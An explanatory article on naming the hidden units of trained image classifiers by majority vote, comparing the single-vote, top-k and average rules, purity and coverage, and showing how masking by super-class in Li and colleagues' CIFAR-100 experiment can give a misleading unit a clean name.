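# Labelling the hidden units of a trained classifier by majority vote, and how the labels mislead

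## What is being labelled: units, activations and concepts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "flowers" or "trees". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings a computer adjusts using labelled examples. The network computes hundreds or thousands of intermediate numbers before it gives an answer, and researchers would like to know what each one stands for. They often show the trained network a large collection of labelled pictures, note which pictures produce the highest values of one of these numbers, and name the number after the most common label among those pictures. If that label is "rose", the researchers say they have found a "rose unit". The method takes little effort and nearly always yields a name, even when the number has no settled meaning.

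### From picture to class

A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels reaches the network as 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The first layer computes a new set of numbers from these, the second layer computes another set from the first layer's results, and so on. The neurons in between are "hidden" because they are neither input nor output. In a common design each of them computes

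a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the previous layer's numbers, and the weights w and the constant b belong to that neuron and stay fixed once training ends. A negative total becomes zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that picture.

Networks for images are often convolutional. In these networks, a neuron's weights form a small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, which researchers call a channel. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes the usual next step, which is to take the grid's average or maximum so that the channel gives one number per picture. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit broadly as any part of the network that turns an input into a single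 number. Here, more narrowly, a *unit* is one hidden neuron or one channel, and its *activation* is the number it gives for one input.

The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The *penultimate layer* is the one right next to those scores, in the usage of Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*. A lot of unit-naming happens there because the link to the answer is so simple. The score for "flowers" is just a weighted sum of the penultimate activations:

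score(flowers) = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ + c

A unit with activation 2 and weight 3 for "flowers" adds 6 to the flower score, and the same unit may lower the score for "trees". ResNet-50, the widely used network that Singla and Feizi studied, has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer.

Nobody decides in advance what any of those units should stand for. A training program runs the network on a picture, compares the scores with the correct class, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times over the training pictures. The correct class specifies only what the last layer should give. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in the paper that popularised this way of training, described hidden units as ones "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation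 of large AI models with SemanticLens*, contrast this with an aeroplane, whose wings and wheels have known jobs because engineers assigned them. What a hidden unit responds to is a by-product of getting the classes right, and someone has to find it out afterwards.

Training does not force a network to keep one meaning in one unit. Dreyer and colleagues found over a hundred dog-related units in a single ResNet-50. They also describe units that respond to several unrelated things, so any single name for one of these units will be partly wrong.

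### Labels and the CIFAR-100 hierarchy

Researchers name a unit by showing the trained network a *probing set*, a collection of pictures whose content is already labelled. The set can be the training pictures, a portion held back from training, or a collection assembled for the job, and its labels need not be the ones the network learned from. In this literature a "concept" usually means a short human description such as "cat". Yan and colleagues define a concept more precisely as a function that gives each picture a probability of showing the thing described. For hand-labelled pictures, that probability is 1 or 0.

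CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, suits this kind of study because every picture has two labels, a specific *sub-class* and a broader *super-class*. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 100 sub-classes, each with 500 training pictures and 100 test pictures, and groups them into 20 super-classes of five. The super-class "flowers", for instance, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. Each sub-class makes up 1% of the 10,000 test pictures, and each super-class makes up 5%.

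An experimenter can therefore train a network on the 20 super-class labels alone, then use the 100 sub-class labels to probe it. The training labels don't identify which flowers are roses, so a unit that responded to roses and little else would suggest that the network had learned this distinction without being trained to make it.

People devised the hierarchy for convenience, and some of its groupings are odd. "Vehicles 1" contains bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains, while "vehicles 2" contains lawn-mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. Krizhevsky concedes that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables. A network that has to separate buses from streetcars and group rockets with lawn-mowers may well form internal groupings that match none of the hundred names.

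### Why researchers want names

One reason to label units is to explain a network's decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They named each unit after the visual concept whose position in the pictures best matched the regions where the unit was most active. The four units that mattered most to the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. These labels give a readable but partial account of how the network recognises a ski resort.

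Labelling units can also reveal features that the network was not trained to detect. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that a network trained only to recognise scenes develops detectors for the objects in them. In the later study by Bau and colleagues, one unit became an airplane detector, although the training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "airplane". The 512 units in that unit's layer together matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours.

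The highest-stakes use of unit labels is checking whether a model relies on cues it should not. Dreyer and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised the class "ox" partly through units for palm trees and watermarks, which happen to appear with oxen in the training photographs. In a skin-cancer classifier, they found units for band-aids, rulers and reddish skin. Singla and Feizi had people inspect 1,160 pairs, each consisting of a class and a unit in the penultimate layer, using the five pictures from the class that activated the unit most. For 160 of the pairs, most of the inspectors judged that the unit responded to the background or to a separate object.

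Much of this work is now automatic. In *LINE* (2026), a language model proposes names for a unit and refines them after seeing how strongly the unit responds to synthetic pictures of each. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) has AI agents rate the features of a chest X-ray classifier for pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung. The scale runs from 0 for real evidence of the condition to 10 for a giveaway such as a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat it. (Those features come from a second network that re-expresses the activations, so they are not single neurons.)

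A clinician who trusts a wrong name for a neuron is worse off than one who has no explanation. Yan and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model whose developers attribute its decision to a "lung opacity" neuron, when the neuron responds to markings specific to one hospital.

### Three things "rose unit" can mean

Someone who calls a unit a "rose unit" may be making any of three claims:

- Roses are common among the unit's strongest inputs.
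- The unit's activation tells roses from other things, because it is high for roses and low for the rest.
- The network uses the unit to handle roses, and would do worse on them without it.

Bau and colleagues offer evidence of each kind in one study. The pictures that most activate their airplane unit do show airplanes. To test whether the unit's activation distinguishes airplanes from other things, they applied a simple cut-off to it on ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs. This reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, where guessing would give 50%. To test whether the network uses such units, they switched some off. Without the four units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. However, this test didn't involve the airplane unit,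 and the researchers had picked those four units because switching off each one lowered accuracy the most.

A unit can be active for nearly every picture of a thing without distinguishing that thing from others. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) named the 64 units of one layer by comparing the objects in each unit's strongest pictures with those in its weakest. They confirmed a name if the unit was active for at least 80% of web pictures of the thing named, and 32 units passed. One of them, named "cars", was active for 97.5% of car pictures. But on another batch of pictures, its average activation was 1.66 for cars and 1.59 for other things, so it couldn't be used to pick out cars. Chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.27). Two more of the 32, "plant" and "field", failed the same comparison.

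A unit in the penultimate layer could also separate roses from everything else perfectly and still have a weight near zero in every class score, in which case the network makes no use of it. Or a unit may matter while most of the relevant computation happens elsewhere in the network. Dreyer and colleagues removed the 40 units (out of 512) that they had tied to unwanted cues in the skin-cancer classifier, but the cues kept most of their influence. Adding a red tint still reduced the model's accuracy on harmless lesions and other non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%.

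A majority vote credits a picture's label to the unit or units that the picture activates most. It therefore measures only how common a label such as "rose" is among a unit's strongest inputs. According to *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), most existing methods also draw their candidate names only from highly activating examples.

### Purity and coverage

Four counts are enough to set the claim about strongest inputs apart from the claim about telling roses from other things. Sort every picture in the probing set by whether it carries the label "rose" and by whether the unit is active for it. Take the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-100, and an invented unit that counts as active for its 200 strongest inputs:

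| | Rose | Not a rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Unit not active | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Purity* is the share of the unit's strongest inputs, or of its votes, that carry its label, here 60/200, or 30%. *Coverage* is the share of all pictures with that label that activate the unit, here 60/100, or 60%. "Rose" could well win the vote at this unit, since 30% is a large share when there are a hundred possible labels, even though 70% of the strongest inputs show something else. The unit's votes supply only the top row of the table. Calculating coverage also requires the number of rose pictures in the whole probing set. The table does not show what the network does with the activation.

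Both figures depend on where "active" begins, and that is the experimenter's choice. If only the 50 strongest inputs count, and 30 of them are roses, purity rises to 60% and coverage drops to 30%. The two always obey

coverage = purity × (number of active inputs ÷ number of inputs with the label)

so with 50 active inputs and 100 roses, coverage cannot exceed 50% however good the unit is. Real units shift just as much with the cut-off. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, report a "building" unit with some activation above zero for 89% of building pictures and for 72% of pictures without buildings. When they counted only activations above 60% of the unit's maximum, the figure for pictures without buildings fell to 2.3%.

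An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why neither fraction is enough by itself. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" unit is active for the first three. Only the label "pet" scores 100% on both purity and coverage. "Animal" also has a purity of 100%, although it is too broad, but its coverage is 50%. "Dog" and "cat" both have a coverage of 100%, although they are too narrow.

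A unit can be active for a small fraction of the pictures without a concept and still have low purity. In the table, the invented unit is active for 140 of the 9,900 pictures without roses, or 1.4%, yet 70% of the pictures that activate it contain no rose. Dalal and colleagues confuse the two fractions. They found that a "buffet" unit exceeded a fifth of its maximum activation on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, and concluded that a detection at that level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But if buffets are rare in the pictures the network sees, most detections could be wrong.

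Purity and coverage are known in statistics as precision and recall, but papers on unit labelling match these terms in opposite ways. Dalal and colleagues use precision for purity and recall for coverage. Oikarinen and colleagues use recall for purity and precision for coverage, because they treat the unit's activation as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. The same three people, writing later that year as Yan and colleagues, use recall for coverage. Recall scores from different papers may therefore measure different quantities, and using the words "purity" and "coverage" avoids this confusion. Sen Sarma and colleagues, however, use "coverage" for the share of a unit's strongest and weakest pictures, taken together, that a candidate name sorts correctly.

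## How the majority vote works

Purity and coverage describe a unit that already has a label. To choose the label, an experimenter records each unit's activation for every picture in the probing set and counts the pictures' labels. The experimenter can use any of three counting rules, which can give the same unit different labels.

Under the *single-vote rule*, each picture gives its label to one unit:

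1. Start an empty list for every unit.
2. Run the network on a picture and find the unit with the highest activation.
3. Add the picture's label to that unit's list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the rest of the probing set.
5. Name each unit after the most frequent label in its list.

Li, Jia and Wang labelled the units of a trained image classifier this way in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors* (2016), but only a small group of units could receive each picture's vote.

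Under the *top-k rule*, the experimenter takes the k pictures that activate a unit most strongly and names the unit after the most common label among them. A picture may be in the top k for many units or for none.

Under the *average rule*, the experimenter averages the unit's activation over all the pictures with each label, then gives the unit the label with the highest average. There are no votes, and every picture affects every unit's label, even if it barely activates the unit.

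### One unit, three names

Take two invented units, U and V, and nine pictures of flowers. The table gives each unit's activation for each picture, in the same order in both rows:

| | Three roses | Three tulips | Three poppies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit U | 5, 4, 3 | 10, 9, 0 | 8, 7, 7 |
| Unit V | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 11, 3 | 9, 8, 5 |

The single-vote rule labels U "rose", because the only inputs on which it beats V are the three roses and the last poppy. The top-k rule with k = 3 labels U "tulip", because its strongest inputs are two tulips and a poppy. With k = 5, the strongest inputs are three poppies and two tulips, so the label changes to "poppy". The average rule also labels U "poppy", because its average activation is 7.3 for poppies, 6.3 for tulips and 4.0 for roses. V is a "tulip" unit under all three rules.

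U is labelled "rose" even though roses activate it less than almost anything else. It gets the roses' votes only because V responds to them even more weakly. The single-vote rule compares units with each other, while the other two rules are applied to each unit separately.

That comparison can depend on the scale of a neuron's activations, which can change without affecting the network's answers. Suppose someone multiplies V's incoming weights and its constant by ten, and divides its outgoing weights by ten. With the max(0, …) neurons common in image classifiers, the two changes cancel and the network gives exactly the same answers. But V's activations are ten times larger, so V gets all nine votes. U gets no votes and so has no label, and V has a three-way tie. The labels from the top-k and average rules stay the same.

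### Self-organising maps

The single-vote rule came from the self-organising map, where it makes more sense. Teuvo Kohonen introduced the map in the early 1980s to arrange unlabelled data by similarity. It is a grid of units, and each unit holds a model, which is a list of numbers as long as an input. During training, a program finds the model closest to each input and shifts that model, along with those of neighbouring units, towards the input. Similar inputs end up at nearby units, but training doesn't label the units.

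Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, calls the naming step "calibration" and gives two methods. The first is to label each model with the class of most of the inputs that match it best. This is the single-vote rule, with the closest unit in place of the most active one. Khacef, Rodriguez and Miramond (2020), in *Improving Self-Organizing Maps with Unsupervised Feature Extraction*, make the link explicit by defining a unit's activation as

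a = e^(−d/α)

where d is the distance between the input and the unit's model, and α is a positive constant. The closest unit then always has the highest activation. van Heerden (2024), in *Neuron Labeling for Self-Organizing Maps Using a Novel Example-Centric Algorithm*, sets the method out as an algorithm and traces it to a 1989 work by Kohonen.

Kohonen recommends his second method, the top-k rule, when labelled inputs are so scarce that the first method produces too many ties or leaves some units with no inputs. He sets k between about six and a hundred, depending on the amount of data and the size of the map.

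Every unit in a map measures the distance from the input to its own model, so it is reasonable to compare them and pick the closest. The units of an ordinary classifier have no common scale, so a few units with large activations could collect most of the votes. An experimenter who applies the single-vote rule to a classifier should check for this first.

### Spiking networks

The average rule appears in work on spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses, as nerve cells do. A unit's activation is the rate at which it fires. Diehl and Cook (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, trained such a network on 60,000 handwritten digits without their labels. Each unit that fired suppressed the others, and each came to respond to a typical digit shape. Diehl and Cook then froze the weights and, in the only step that used labels, assigned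 each unit the digit to which it responded most strongly on average.

Diehl and Cook classified a new digit by averaging the firing of all the units with each label and choosing the label with the highest average. Accuracy on 10,000 test digits was 82.9% with 100 units and 95.0% with 6,400. They compare the network to a self-organising map, and *C-SOM SNN* (2026), which combines the two designs, still builds on their network.

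A score like 95.0% depends on both the labels and how the experimenter combines the labelled units. Saunders, Siegelmann and colleagues (2018), in *STDP Learning of Image Patches with Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks*, used the average rule to label units and then tried several ways of combining them. They use the word "voting" only for this later step. With the same labelling method, one network design had an accuracy of 63.1% when every unit counted, 61.1% when only the most active unit counted, and 68.0% when only the most active tenth counted.

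Khacef and colleagues brought a version of the average rule back to self-organising maps. They divide each unit's activation by that of the most active unit for the same picture, so no picture can add more than 1 to a unit's total for a class. They then divide each total by the number of pictures in that class. With 256 units, they reached 96.9% accuracy using labels for 1% of the training digits.

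### Scoring a set of labels

The single-vote rule has a simple score of its own. Treat each unit's name as a guess about every picture in its list, and work out the share of guesses that are right. Here is an invented vote with 30 pictures, ten for each of three labels:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Votes | Winning label | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 | cat | 60% |
| Unit B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | cat | 44% |
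| Unit C | 0 | 4 | 7 | 11 | fox | 64% |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | | |

The names are right for 6 + 4 + 7 = 17 of the 30 pictures, or 57%. No unit gets the name "dog", although a third of the pictures show dogs. The dogs are spread over all three units, and cats outnumber them at two units and foxes at the third. The names are therefore right for all ten cats, seven of the ten foxes and none of the ten dogs.

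Statisticians know this score from cluster analysis, where a program sorts items into groups without using labels and someone then compares the groups with known classes. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives the formula

purity = (1/N) × Σₖ maxⱼ |ωₖ ∩ cⱼ|

where N is the number of items, ωₖ is the set of items in cluster k, and cⱼ is the set of items in class j. In words, count the members of the commonest class in each cluster, add up the counts, and divide by N. The textbook's example has 17 items in three clusters, whose commonest classes have 5, 4 and 3 members, so its purity is 12/17, or 0.71.

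Under the single-vote rule, every picture goes to exactly one unit, so the units' lists are clusters and the accuracy of the labels is the purity of the clustering. This purity is the average of the units' purities, weighted by each unit's number of votes. The other two rules don't divide the pictures this way, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

The labels' accuracy therefore shares a known weakness of purity: high scores are easier to reach with more clusters. If every item has its own cluster, purity is 100%. Likewise, if a unit receives only one vote, its label always matches that vote.

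Choosing the names and scoring them on the same pictures makes this worse. Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, points out that choosing the names on one part of the data and scoring them on another would answer many of the objections. Diehl and Cook did this, choosing labels on the training digits and scoring them on the test digits. The 30-picture example uses the same pictures for both steps, and unit B is a "cat" unit by one vote, so a fresh set of pictures could easily make it a "dog" unit.

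### Many units per label, or one

In that example two units share the label "cat". This is a *many-to-one* assignment, because any number of units can have the same label. The alternative is a *one-to-one* assignment, in which each label goes to at most one unit. The best of the six ways to give three labels to three units makes A "cat", B "dog" and C "fox", which is right for 6 + 3 + 7 = 16 of the 30 pictures.

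Every label now has a unit, but B's label doesn't match its majority vote, since B received four votes for cat and three for dog. C received more dog votes than B did.

Researchers often build a one-to-one assignment greedily. They take the largest count in the table, fix that pair, cross out its row and column, and repeat. In the example this gives 7, then 6, then 3, which is the best possible result. But the greedy method can also miss the best assignment. If one unit has five cats and four dogs, and another has four cats and no dogs, it labels the first unit "cat" and the second "dog", which gets five right. The opposite assignment would get eight right.

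Computational linguists have long had to choose between the two kinds of assignment. Johnson trained a statistical model to sort the words of *Wall Street Journal* articles into groups, without telling it which words were nouns or verbs, and then matched the groups to parts of speech. These are his average scores over ten runs:

| Number of groups | Many-to-one accuracy | One-to-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|
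| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 25 | 56% | 46% |
| 50 | 62% | 40% |

The model made groups of fairly similar size, but six parts of speech account for over 55% of the words, so several groups shared the same frequent part of speech. Many-to-one scoring gives credit for all of these groups, while one-to-one scoring gives credit for only one. *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023) describes the same general pattern, in which many-to-one accuracy tends to rise and one-to-one accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups grows.

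The choice of accuracy measure can change which method scores higher. Johnson also tried a training method that favours groups of unequal size. With 50 groups, it scored higher than the original method on one-to-one accuracy (47% to 40%) but lower on many-to-one accuracy (50% to 62%).

Many-to-one assignment is usually the more natural way to name a classifier's units, because one-to-one assignment would allow only one of the many dog-related units that Dreyer and colleagues found to be named "dog". But if a researcher claims that each sub-class has its own unit, one-to-one accuracy is the fairer test, because many-to-one accuracy can be fairly high even when some sub-classes have no unit.

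### Ties and empty units

Ties and empty lists become common when there are many units and few pictures. The 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-100 would give the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer fewer than five votes each on average.

Under the single-vote rule, Kohonen breaks a tie by counting the votes over a wider neighbourhood of the map. This isn't possible in an ordinary classifier because its units have no meaningful neighbours. Under the top-k rule, he raises k until one label leads. In the flower example, unit U has two tulips and two poppies at k = 4. Raising k to 5 adds a third poppy, which makes U a "poppy" unit.

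Software may settle ties less carefully. SoundSoftware's *som_autolabel*, a copy of a function from a toolbox that Kohonen's group developed, picks whichever tied label comes first in the list, so shuffling the pictures could rename the unit. *Rotation and flipping invariant self-organizing maps with astronomical images* (2024), a guide for astronomers, suggests the better approach of keeping all the labels when several have similar counts, or marking the unit as ambiguous. This also deals with near-ties such as unit B's, where a lead of one vote means very little.

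A unit that wins no pictures is empty and has no label under the single-vote rule. On van Heerden's example map of iris flowers, 38.8% of the units were empty. A new flower whose best match is one of these units stays unclassified. Van Heerden gives each empty unit the label of its closest example, which amounts to the top-k rule with k = 1, but he expects these labels to be less accurate than the rest. In *api som*, part of a software package for analysing satellite images, Santos labels empty units "NoClass".

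A unit can get no votes and still respond to pictures. After V is rescaled in the flower example, U's list is empty, yet U is active for eight of the nine pictures. An experimenter who drops units with empty lists may be discarding units that respond strongly and selectively but always rank below another unit.

### What the winning label leaves out

The "majority vote" is actually a plurality vote, in which a unit gets the label with the most votes even if that label has less than half of them. Unit B, for example, is labelled "cat" with 44% of its votes. The share can be far smaller when there are a hundred labels. A label could then win with two votes out of 100, as long as no other label had more than one.

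Someone who reads only "A: cat, B: cat, C: fox" cannot tell that A's name has better support than B's, or that the probing set included dogs. The labels lose the most information about C, whose 11 votes all came from dogs and foxes, which belong to the same animal family. "Fox" is the right name under the rule, but the full counts suggest that C may respond to something dogs and foxes share.

The accuracy score doesn't reflect this either. Graça, Ganchev and colleagues (2014) observe in *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction* that many-to-one accuracy depends only on each cluster's most frequent label. A cluster split almost evenly between nouns and adjectives scores the same as one with the same number of nouns and a mix of other parts of speech. Likewise, C would add seven correct pictures to the score whether its other four votes came from dogs or from four unrelated things.

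Some measures use all the counts, including normalised mutual information, which Stanford NLP recommends. It is the amount that knowing a picture's unit reduces the uncertainty about its label, divided by the average of the uncertainty about the label and the uncertainty about the unit. The result is 0 if the unit gives no information about the label and 1 if the units match the labels perfectly. For the 30-picture table it is 0.22, which suggests a much weaker match than the 57% accuracy does. It still doesn't show which labels a unit mixes up, so it can't replace the counts.

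Publishing the counts takes almost no extra work because the vote already produces them. Santos's code keeps each unit's class probabilities as well as its winning label. The function *som_autolabel* has a "vote" setting, which keeps only the winning label, and a "freq" setting, which keeps every label with its count. Under "freq", unit C's label would be "fox(7), dog(4)".

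## Restricting the vote to a group of candidate units

Under the single-vote rule, a picture can vote for any unit in the layer, but an experimenter can decide in advance which units each picture may vote for. Li and colleagues did this in 2016 to test whether a network trained only on broad categories would develop units for the finer categories inside them. They concluded that it would, provided that related units competed with each other during training.

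### Making units compete

Li and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, using only the 20 super-class labels. A residual network is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers past the block and add it to the output. The wide version has more channels per layer, in this case ten times the usual number. The penultimate layer had 100 units in 20 groups of five, with one group for each super-class. The score for a super-class was the highest activation in its group, an operation called max pooling:

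score(flowers) = max(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, a₅)

The training labels therefore specified which group should contain a high activation, but not which of its five units.

Max pooling alone does little to make the units respond to different flowers, because the flower score is just as high if all five are active for every flower. *Auto-clustering Output Layer* (2017), which describes a similar network with several output units per parent class, also notes that such units don't really compete unless the designer adds something to make them.

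Li and colleagues added an activation function that they called group softmax. Let zᵢ be unit i's total before the activation function, meaning its weighted inputs plus its constant. In a group of five, the unit's activation is then

aᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (1 + e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃) + e^(z₄) + e^(z₅))

All five units have the same denominator, so raising one unit's total lowers the activations of the other four. The 1 represents a sixth possibility, the "ground state", in which no unit in the group is active.

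The formula comes from a Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model whose units are either on or off. Li and colleagues set the connection between any two units in the same group to minus infinity, so every state with both on has zero probability. A group of five then has six possible states, five with a single unit on and one with all of them off. The all-off state has a total of zero, and e⁰ = 1. A unit's activation is the probability that it is on.

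Suppose a picture gives the five flower units totals of 2, 0, 0, −1 and −1. Their activations are 0.66, 0.09, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.03, and the ground state has the remaining 0.09. If a picture of a tank gives all five units a total of −3, each activation is 0.04, and the ground state has probability 0.80. An ordinary softmax, which lacks the 1 in the denominator, would give each unit 0.20 for the tank, because the five activations would have to sum to 1.

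The flower score approaches 1 only when one unit's activation approaches 1 and the other four approach 0. Training therefore rewards the network for assigning each flower clearly to one unit, but it doesn't directly reward using all five, so the network could in principle assign every flower to the same unit. Li and colleagues expected the random starting weights to make the units slightly different, and competition to widen those differences.

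They saw some sign of this in a separate network they trained on CIFAR-10, a companion collection with ten classes. The filters in its first layer competed in pairs, and the two filters in a pair tended to pick out complementary patterns, such as vertical and horizontal edges.

Group softmax affects the labels only through training. The unit with the highest total in a group also has the highest activation, so removing the softmax from the trained network wouldn't change which of the five units a picture activates most.

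### How each picture votes

Li and colleagues then named the 100 units by the single-vote rule, using the sub-class labels of the test pictures, but added a step called *masking*. They looked up each picture's true super-class, ignored every unit outside that super-class's group, and gave the vote to the most active of the five units that remained. A rose picture's vote therefore goes to one of the five flower units, even if a unit in the "fruit and vegetables" group is more active.

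In this network, masking changes a picture's vote only if the network predicts the wrong super-class. Each super-class's score is the highest activation in its group of units, so the most active unit in the whole layer always belongs to the predicted super-class. When that prediction is right, the masked and unmasked votes go to the same unit.

Li and colleagues don't report how often the choice was right. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, trained wide residual networks on the same 20 super-classes, and one of the better networks reached 82.31% test accuracy. At that accuracy, masking would redirect about 18% of the votes.

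Max pooling also makes the single-vote rule more suitable here than in an ordinary classifier, whose units have no common scale. The units in a group here share a scale, because rescaling one would change the maximum and no outgoing weights could cancel the change.

### The results

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small set of pictures from ImageNet, with 66 sub-classes in ten super-classes. It had 84,321 training pictures and 3,300 test pictures, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. On both collections they also trained a control network with the same design but no group softmax. For comparison with ordinary supervised learning, they trained a network in the style of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on the sub-class labels themselves. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, with the standard deviation:

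| | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| With competition | 43.96% ± 0.85 | 35.40% ± 0.62 |
| Without competition | 22.47% ± 3.26 | 9.83% ± 1.76 |
| Stated chance level | 20.00% | 17.33% |
| Supervised AlexNet | 50.31% ± 0.15 | 47.16% ± 0.41 |

Competition nearly doubled the accuracy on CIFAR-100 and more than tripled it on the small ImageNet set. These differences are far larger than the variation between runs, and masking can't easily explain them, since the networks with and without competition went through the same naming procedure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that group softmax made the units' votes match the sub-classes more closely.

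Li and colleagues also concluded that the accuracy was far above chance and approached that of fully supervised learning. The competing units were 6 points behind AlexNet, which was 11 points behind the maxout network, a stronger supervised design with a published accuracy of 61.43% on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues described these gaps as similar. Both conclusions depend on how much the restricted vote helps.

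### What the true super-class is worth

Masking the candidates outside the true super-class cannot lower a classifier's accuracy. If the right answer has the highest score among 100 candidates, it also has the highest score among the five in its own super-class. Masking also corrects some wrong answers, because it removes the candidates that scored higher than the right one.

How much this helps depends on how alike the remaining candidates are. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) trained a network on all 100 sub-classes of CIFAR-100 together. Its accuracy was 49.78% when it had to choose among all of them. A version with a separate set of outputs for each group of ten sub-classes reached 78.78% when told which group to use. The groups were random, so the ten candidates would often have been easy to tell apart.

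The benefit is smaller when the groups are natural categories, because the most similar candidates stay in the same group. Wen, Lekkala and colleagues (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, studied 253 sub-classes of ImageNet in ten super-classes. A single network choosing among all 253 was 71.18% accurate. When they trained a separate network for each super-class and used the true super-class to pick the network, accuracy rose to 75.07%. The gain was about 3 points for dogs but more than 9 for trucks, which a network trained to predict the super-class mistook for cars 17.71% of the time.

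Both studies changed the training as well as the list of candidates, so neither shows exactly what masking would add for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. But the gap between AlexNet and the competing units is only about 6 points, so even a modest gain would matter.

An experimenter can restrict the vote without supplying the true super-class by using the group that the network predicts. Wen and colleagues used a first network to predict the super-class, and its prediction determined which second network to use. This improved on the single network's accuracy by 3.30%, compared with 5.47% when they supplied the true super-class. In the network that Li and colleagues trained, restricting the vote to the predicted super-class gives the same result as the unmasked vote, because the most active unit is always in that super-class.

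In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use a similar restriction for language models. They train a second network to re-express the model's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. Each general feature, such as one for marriage, has a group of specific features, such as those for divorce and engagement. A specific feature can be active only if its general feature is, and the network keeps only one feature per group. No human label determines which group applies.

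### What the group sizes reveal

The layout of the penultimate layer also contains information about the sub-classes. Each group in the CIFAR-100 network had five units because each super-class has five sub-classes, and the groups for the small ImageNet set followed its hierarchy in the same way. Someone looking for unknown sub-classes would have to guess how many units each group needs. With only three flower units, at least two kinds of flower would have no unit of their own, while with twenty, several units might respond to different views of the same flower.

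This information can affect accuracy, as a later method shows. Grcić, Gadetsky and Brbić (2024) introduced FALCON in *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them*. It trains a network to find sub-classes from super-class labels alone. They normally give it the total number of sub-classes, which is 100 for CIFAR-100, and its accuracy on that dataset is then 59.6%. When they used an estimate of 89 instead, accuracy fell to 54.9%.

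FALCON learns which sub-classes belong to which super-class, whereas Li and colleagues fixed this in advance. It still favours an equal number of sub-classes per super-class, which matches CIFAR-100. It recovered the CIFAR-100 hierarchy perfectly, but made some mistakes after Grcić and colleagues removed 32 sub-classes to make the groups unequal.

None of this information identifies the roses. A network designed for five kinds of flower could still divide its flower pictures by background colour or camera angle, and the votes would then match the sub-class labels poorly. The group sizes make the task easier, but they can't account for the whole difference between the networks with and without competition, because both had the same groups.

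### How the wrong unit gets a clean name

Masking also prevents a unit from being named after anything outside its group. A flower unit that receives any votes must be named after one of the five flowers, whatever else activates it.

Take an invented flower unit that responds to round red shapes. Its activation is above 0.5 for 200 of the 10,000 test pictures:

| | Roses | Other flowers | Apples | Sweet peppers | Total |
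|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation above 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 90 | 60 | 200 |
| Masked votes | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

With group softmax, only one unit in a group can have an activation above 0.5, so all 50 of these flowers vote for this unit. Suppose no other flowers do. The unit is then named "rose" with a high purity of 80%, even though roses make up only 20% of the 200 pictures that activate it strongly, while apples make up 45%.

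Votes from apples and peppers are counted within the "fruit and vegetables" group, so they never appear in the flower unit's list. Publishing the full vote counts wouldn't reveal the problem.

Removing the mask might not reveal that the flower unit also responds to apples. If an apple activates the flower unit at 0.6 and an apple unit at 0.9, its vote goes to the apple unit with or without masking. To find the problem, the experimenter has to look at the flower unit's activations across the whole probing set, as the top-k rule does.

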